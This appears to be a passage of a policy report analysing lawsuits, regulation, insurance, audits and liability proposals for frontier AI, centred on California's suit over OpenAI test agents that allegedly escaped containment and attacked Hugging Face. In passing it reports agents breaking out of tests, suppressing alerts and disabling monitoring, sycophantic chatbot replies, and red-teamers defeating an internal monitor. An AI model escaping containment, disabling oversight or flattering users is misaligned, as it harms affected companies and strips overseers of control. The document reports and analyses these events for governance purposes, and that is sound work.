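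### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". OpenAI allegedly left out or removed safeguards that it builds into its public models, and then, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring while breaking its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations.

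The state alleges violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, an old doctrine against interfering with rights that a whole community shares. States have used this doctrine against makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed results. In California, paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to end a case, but a judge ruled for four opioid makers in 2021.

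California wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and remove the alleged nuisance. It also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The size of the penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 escapes from testing, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. If it counted 100,000 customers who had received misleading promises about safety, they could owe a total of $500 million. The second way of counting has a precedent in a 2022 case, in which a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh. The penalty was $1,250 for each of nearly 242,000 violations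 of this law and a related one on false advertising.

OpenAI's largest financial risk may therefore come from what it told customers rather than how it ran its tests. It could reduce that risk in future by improving its safeguards or promising less.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said that since the attack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers' agents did break into outside systems during tests in 2026, so OpenAI has a point about the industry, but a common practice can still be careless.

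### Why the state used a general law

SB 53's maximum penalty per violation is 400 times that of the Unfair Competition Law, but the state had several likely reasons to prefer the older law.

- **Coverage.** SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, and the attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold.
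- **Who wrote the duty.** Much of an SB 53 case would turn on what OpenAI had promised in its own safety framework. A watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model in February, and the company disputed this, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported.
- **Remedies.** SB 53 provides for civil penalties. With the general laws, the state can also ask a judge to order specific changes.
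- **Timing.** SB 53 took effect in January 2026, while the complaint covers assurances that OpenAI allegedly made over several years.

SB 53 looks like a weak defence for OpenAI, which could argue that lawmakers considered AI incidents when they wrote the law and chose not to cover this one. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that another statute protects a company from an unfair-competition claim only if it clearly permits the conduct or bars the claim. SB 53 doesn't permit a developer to let its agents attack other companies, even though it doesn't require the developer to report such attacks.

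A fair notice defence would be stronger. *California's AG Warns Businesses State Is Not AI 'Wild West'* (Clough, 2025) reports that Bonta warned businesses in January 2025 that existing state laws applied to AI. But that warning was about discrimination and people's rights, and a developer couldn't have learned from it how thoroughly to isolate a test environment. On the other hand, few companies would need a regulation to know that they shouldn't hack another company, and OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years.

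If California wins, the court will have to decide what OpenAI must do. An order to use "adequate" safeguards might be too vague to enforce, as the FTC's order against LabMD was. An order that listed network restrictions, monitoring and outside checks would be easier to enforce but might be out of date within a year.

### An advocacy group's hacking suit

Seven weeks before the state sued, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed its own suit over the attack. It claims OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". LASST wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

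The computer crime law covers someone who "knowingly" gains access to a system without permission, and OpenAI's staff apparently didn't know what the agents were doing. LASST relies on a statute, in force since January 2026, that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". Removing that defense doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The statute also allows arguments about whether a harm was foreseeable, which may be why the state insists in its own case that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

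Another obstacle for LASST is that the computer crime law gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data. OpenAI may well argue that only Hugging Face or its customers could bring this claim. Hugging Face has business reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers, so it may not sue. If the direct victim of an attack doesn't sue and nobody else can, whether the developer has to pay depends entirely on public officials.

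### Eighty incidents, 27 published

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the state, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

If these figures are right and count the same kind of event, anyone relying on OpenAI's publications would have known of at most a third of its escapes. OpenAI may have had good reasons for leaving out the others. Some could have been trivial, such as an agent that opened a web page it shouldn't have, or OpenAI might still have been investigating them. But outsiders can't tell a trivial escape from a serious one without the details. The state learned the larger number through an investigation in which it could compel answers.

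The state also did not get everything it wanted through subpoenas. It alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. Withholding details is predictable for a company that expects to be sued. OpenAI might have disclosed more under a duty to report confidentially before any dispute began.

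Neither kind of duty helps if the company doesn't know that something has gone wrong. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A company that monitors its tests poorly can therefore look safer than it is.

The state also uses OpenAI's own publications as evidence. Boone notes that Bonta cites an October report, in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a November study that found more capable models harder to supervise. Private plaintiffs do the same. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over a user's mental health crisis, quotes OpenAI's admission that its GPT-4o model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI published the admission in 2025 to explain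 why it was withdrawing an update.

Suppose a developer faces a $200 million lawsuit, and publishing a frank study of its monitoring would raise its chance of losing by two percentage points. Publication would cost it $4 million on average. If the benefits to its reputation and recruitment are worth only $1 million, the developer will keep the study private, even if other companies could have used it to prevent accidents.

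Keeping a study private doesn't fully protect the company, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. The greater danger is that staff stop doing such studies or stop writing them up, as breach investigators did after the Capital One ruling. California's evidence rules already prevent plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, but a report explaining what went wrong is less certain to be protected.

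The effect on OpenAI's publications seems limited so far. The October report and the November study both appeared after the state announced its investigation in September. However, some of that work was probably already under way, and the state had not yet quoted it in a complaint. What OpenAI and its competitors publish in 2027 will be a better test.

### The FTC and the European Commission

The FTC is also using a general consumer protection law to investigate AI developers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar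 demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

Since the FTC can rarely fine a first offender, the immediate threat is the cost of the inquiry and of a possible long-term order. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, but it did not say it had changed any design. The demands for testimony may matter more to individuals. An executive who has to answer under oath has a personal reason to find out what the company's tests have revealed, since Uber's security chief was convicted for misleading the agency.

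By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover this conduct, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. But the exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, and the Act requires providers of the riskiest models to reduce dangers that come from development as well as from use.

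Neither provision clearly applies here. Real-world testing normally means a planned trial, and OpenAI intended its agents to stay in an isolated environment. The duty to reduce dangers from development clearly applies to a model that is later sold, but less clearly to an experimental one that may never be sold. Any fine would also be difficult to impose because the attack took place in July, before the Commission's power to fine these providers began on August 2.

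If the exemption applies, the EU's large fines and detailed code would have little effect at the stage where these attacks happened, while California's much older and vaguer laws would reach further.

### Chatbots and children

Companies have had longer to respond to lawsuits over chatbots and young users. The first prominent case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, including a claim that the chatbot was a defective product. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided what precautions the company should have taken.

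States followed, starting with Florida, which sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance. Suing Altman personally addresses the worry that executives will leave before any penalty is imposed, though Florida still has to persuade a court that he is liable. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbots.

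The table sets these cases and the California investigation beside the safety changes that followed.

| Legal pressure | Later change | Had the firm announced it earlier? | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024: Garcia sues Character.AI | Within a day: promises of stricter models for minors and reminders after an hour's use | Partly; a pop-up about self-harm was already in place | News coverage; safety work already under way |
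| December 9, 2024: two Texas families sue Character.AI | December 12: a separate model for teenagers, with parental controls to follow | Partly, in October | A Texas state investigation, announced the same day |
| August 26, 2025: the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sue OpenAI | September 29: parental controls in ChatGPT | Apparently not before the day of the suit | News coverage; a warning from 44 attorneys general the day before |
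| September 5, 2025: California and Delaware warn OpenAI about young users | September 16: a plan to estimate users' ages and restrict likely minors | Partly; it had promised more protection for teenagers in August | The Raine suit; a Senate hearing; an FTC inquiry into chatbots |
| September 2025: more families sue Character.AI | October 29: a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, from November 25 | No | The FTC inquiry; a new California law; a proposed federal ban |
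| June to October 2026: Florida and other states sue OpenAI | No specific change in OpenAI's October reply, which cited existing protections | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| September 2026: California announces its Hugging Face investigation | More isolated test environments, tighter internet limits and extra monitoring | Yes, in a report of August 26 | The attack itself; demands from customers and other companies |

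The link between a lawsuit and a safety change looks strongest for OpenAI's parental controls. The company promised them on the day the Raines sued, and the family had asked the court to order parental controls and age checks. But the lawsuit also drew front-page coverage, and the effect of the threat of damages cannot be separated from that of the embarrassment. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters that October, apparently without facing a similar lawsuit over a child's death. It had faced damaging news reports and the same FTC inquiry, so those pressures may be enough to prompt such changes without a lawsuit.

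The attorneys general of California and Delaware have special powers over nonprofits such as OpenAI, according to the Associated Press' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). At the time, they were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure. Later that September, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). A company that needs an official's approval for a multibillion-dollar restructuring has a good reason to cooperate apart from the risk of damages. Regulators rarely have such influence, so other companies might not respond as quickly to a letter.

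Character.AI's ban is the clearest safety investment in the table, because the company gave up business instead of adding a feature. It said it acted partly because of news reports and questions from regulators. It probably lost little business, since it said minors were less than 10 percent of its users. The ban resembles the withdrawals that followed lawsuits over medical implants, but the product's value to the people who lost it is much more doubtful in this case.

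Parental controls cost less but may also achieve less, because they work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager uses a linked account. Children whose parents are least involved therefore get the least protection.

OpenAI announced the changes to its test environments almost three months before California sued, so the suit can't have caused them. The company may have acted partly because it expected a suit, which was easy to predict after the attack. But it also had to protect its own systems, which the agents had also broken into.

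## Models and proposals for combining rules and liability for frontier AI

The laws and lawsuits described so far mostly target the companies that train frontier models. But many people use those models through products made by other firms, such as a travel agency's chatbot or a medical screening tool. A government that wants these products to be safe can regulate the model's developer, the firm that adapts the model, or both.

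### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model one developer and one adapter who share the revenue from a product. Safer products earn more. The order of moves is important:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the adapter or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
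3. The developer decides how safe to make the base model.
4. The adapter sees the base model and decides how much safety to add.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and a firm pays x² to add x units of safety. Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. The adapter moves last and adds safety until adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. It therefore adds 0.25, however safe the base model is. The developer does the same calculation and also adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5.

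Now suppose the adapter's product must reach a safety level of 0.49. If the developer contributes nothing, the adapter has to supply all 0.49. This costs the adapter 0.240 and brings in 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The developer saves its whole safety budget of 0.0625 and loses only 0.005 in revenue. The rule has made the product slightly less safe, because the developer can rely on the adapter to meet the requirement.

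| Minimum standard | Developer's safety | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Final product: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Base model: 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Base model: 0.50; final product: 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With the same equal split of revenue, a standard of 0.38 would also lead the developer to stop investing, but final safety would fall further, by almost a quarter. A standard below 0.375 would change nothing, and one above 0.5 would make the product safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two firms share the revenue, some standard just below the unregulated level makes the product less safe.

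In this example, standards on both firms double the level of safety and raise both firms' profits. Without them, each firm ignores the half of the revenue that goes to its partner, so both invest too little. If they promised each other to invest more, the adapter would gain by breaking its promise once the developer had spent its money. A rule makes the promise binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

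### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that serves several competing adapters. The adapters pay for accidents, for example when a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation. In this model, a minimum standard for either the developer or the adapters never reduces total safety investment. Two differences in assumptions seem to explain the disagreement.

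One difference between the models is how adapters respond to a less safe base model. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the adapter adds 0.25 to safety however safe the base model is, so without a rule, any cut by the developer makes the final product less safe. In Tsoy's model, adapters aim for a total amount of safety training. If they want 100 units and the developer supplies 40, they add 60, and if it supplies 30, they add 70. A rule that requires 90 units would not change the total, because the adapters would bring it to 100 anyway.

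The models also differ in when the firms agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on how to split the revenue before the developer invests. Once a rule has fixed the safety of the final product, a safer base model only reduces the adapter's costs, and the developer gets none of the saving. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate fees after the developer has invested, so the developer earns a higher fee if its base model makes compliance cheaper. A strict rule on adapters can therefore lead the developer to invest more.

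The developer may still invest too little. Suppose it could spend $6 million on safety work that would save each of five adapters $2 million. The industry would gain $4 million. But if the developer can collect only half of the $10 million saving in fees, it would lose $1 million on the work, so it doesn't do it. Together, the adapters would be willing to pay more, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the developer, partly funded by taxes on the industry, could help. A minimum standard for the base model could also help, though an overly strict one might drive the developer out of the market or lead adapters to stop using its model.

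Tsoy's timing seems closer to that of a firm buying access to an existing AI model. The arrangement in the other paper looks more like a long-term partnership signed before the developer has built its next AI model. Neither paper's model has been tested against data, and both assume that the regulator enforces its standards perfectly.

Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risks. It covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer with more training data. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophes, and the attack on Hugging Face came from a developer's own test and involved no adapter. The main proposals for such risks each address a different weakness in rules or liability.

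### Insurance for harms a developer can't pay for

A developer that caused $50 billion of harm might be unable to pay for it, an example of the judgment-proof problem. Trout proposes requiring developers to buy insurance, but expects the requirement's effect to depend heavily on how lawmakers write it.

| | The design Trout rejects | The design Trout favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and firms that use their models | A few frontier developers |
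| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Cover from the developer's own insurance subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |

Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million. Trout therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as operators of nuclear power plants did. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to make sure the others are careful. If developers couldn't agree to form one, the government would force insurance companies to share the risk.

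Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the coverage amount for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. If the 10 percent rate also applied to $2 billion of coverage, the premium would be $200 million a year, about what Anthropic earned per day in the third quarter of 2026. But $2 billion would cover only 4 percent of a $50 billion disaster, and a large developer might be able to raise that amount without insurance. The main benefit of insurance would therefore have to come from the insurer checking the developer's safeguards before anything goes wrong.

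The main dispute is whether an insurer could do this well. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that insurers will struggle to price the risk of an individual AI company, based on the record of cyber insurance. Trout replies that a government agency would struggle too, and that insurers can refuse to cover a developer that lacks particular safeguards. Even a crude premium based on the size of a company's operations would make it more expensive to deploy risky models widely.

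That reply is only partly convincing, because a premium based on size gives a careful developer no discount. Insurers in Texas could look at an oil producer's safety record, but insurers covering AI have almost no history of catastrophic losses to learn from.

### Outside audits for hidden conduct

Insurers and regulators need to know what happens inside a developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits that cover the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, and define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so even a good audit can't yet guarantee that a developer isn't hiding something important. Brundage and colleagues recommend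 the second level for the leading companies in the near term.

Assessors can see more if they work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine data from the affected infrastructure, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded assessors.

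The most serious objection to audits is that the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving to or from jobs at developers. They also propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and a body with government-approved standards that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They want to find other ways of paying auditors as well. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain business from the proposal, but that doesn't weaken the case for changing who pays.

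Audits can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models. The yearly audits that Illinois will require could miss most of what happens between them. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Assessors who work with one developer continuously may become too friendly with its staff or stop noticing familiar problems. The study of repeat visits by FDA inspectors gives some reason to rotate assessors.

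### Safe harbours for companies that fear disclosure

An embedded assessor may find something that later helps a plaintiff. Charnock and colleagues say developers may worry about this, and suggest agreeing in advance on how to publish findings, redact sensitive details and respond to legal demands for documents. Such an agreement can reassure a developer, but only a change in the law could override a subpoena.

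Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and audits, provided that auditors follow established best practice. The developer in the earlier example kept a frank safety study private because it feared a lawsuit, and would publish the study if plaintiffs couldn't use it as evidence.

But a developer could then put its most damaging facts into an audit to keep them out of court. The best answer is to protect the auditor's report but not the facts or conduct it describes. A plaintiff could still use the original logs and question employees, and the developer would still have to pay for any harm. Brundage and colleagues similarly want to avoid what they call a "liability gap". But narrower protection will reassure a developer's lawyers less, so lawmakers can't fully satisfy both developers and plaintiffs.

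### Approval before release for irreversible harm

Damages and insurance can't undo a disaster, and a developer can't recall every copy of a model once it has published the weights, so regulators have to act beforehand to prevent such harm.

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of irreversible harm. A review would detect the danger half the time and cost $200 million in delay. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, which is more than it would cost. If the chance of disaster were 0.1 percent, the same review would prevent only $50 million of expected harm, which is less than it would cost. The case for requiring approval therefore depends on a probability that nobody can yet estimate well.

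A US executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a framework for reviewing certain frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Participation is voluntary, so the framework lacks the main feature of an approval system, the power to refuse a release.

Even compulsory approval could come too late if it applied only at release. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during testing. Supporters can reply that the review should come before a developer gives a powerful model access to tools or uses it for internal work. That would be early enough, but it would also put officials in charge of everyday research decisions. The officials would need a reliable test of whether a model is safe enough, and METR wasn't confident that even Anthropic's own methods would detect a higher risk.

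### Strict liability for risks nobody has specified

Regulators can't require a precaution that nobody has thought of, but strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new precautions themselves. Negligence liability gives them a weaker incentive. Trout notes that, in practice, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with the best practice in its industry. If every developer tests its agents in insecure environments, a court may not find any of them careless. OpenAI's complaint that California had singled it out for an industry-wide problem would carry much less weight under strict liability.

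Trout also thinks compulsory insurance works better with strict liability than with negligence. Under negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry could save money by keeping accepted standards low, since its customers would then rarely be at fault. Under strict liability, it would have to pay regardless of fault, so it would gain from safety research that prevents accidents.

Moving liability between firms may have little effect. In Tsoy's model, transferring part of the adapters' existing liability to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer passes the cost on. New liability makes safety work more valuable, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which reduces the incentive to invest. Total investment rises if safety work can prevent most accidents.

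Strict liability could also drive useful products off the market, as lawsuits over implant materials seem to have done. Lawmakers could limit this by applying it only to severe harms and capping total damages. Trout believes a high cap would barely weaken incentives, since developers probably wouldn't take many more precautions once potential damages passed a certain level. Victims would still have to show which system hurt them, which is a harder problem. Trout accepts that liability works poorly for widespread or long-delayed harms with no clear cause, so those need rules.

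### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord includes independent audits and protection against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

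The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to deadlines in December.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
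| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

The auditors could start work a year before Illinois's compulsory audits begin in January 2028. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on December 31, without changing anything that month.

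Critics object that the companies are policing themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies set their own internal standards, so an auditor who checked only whether a developer met its own standards could approve one whose standards were very weak.

One reply is that the accord is a first step. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making it binding. Another is that voluntary public promises can have legal force, as in the FTC's deception cases and California's suit against OpenAI. But this works better for specific promises than vague ones, so a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to keep its standards general.

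### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

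The requirement to prove an imminent catastrophe is its greatest weakness. The developer would hold most of the evidence, and by the time officials could prove that the danger was imminent, it might be too late to prevent the catastrophe. A court should still check the government's reasons, since officials might otherwise block a model on weak evidence or for political reasons, but that doesn't require such a demanding test. Congress could let a judge block a model temporarily on evidence of a substantial risk, then require stronger proof for a longer ban.

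Allowing unlicensed evaluators would make it easier to expand a field with few experts, but developers could then choose a weak or friendly evaluator unless another rule prevented it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be accredited for this reason.

Anthropic answered the criticism about state laws by saying that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. A single national law would spare developers from following several slightly different state laws. But if the final version overrode the Illinois law without requiring audits, it would cancel that state's mandatory audits before the first one took place.
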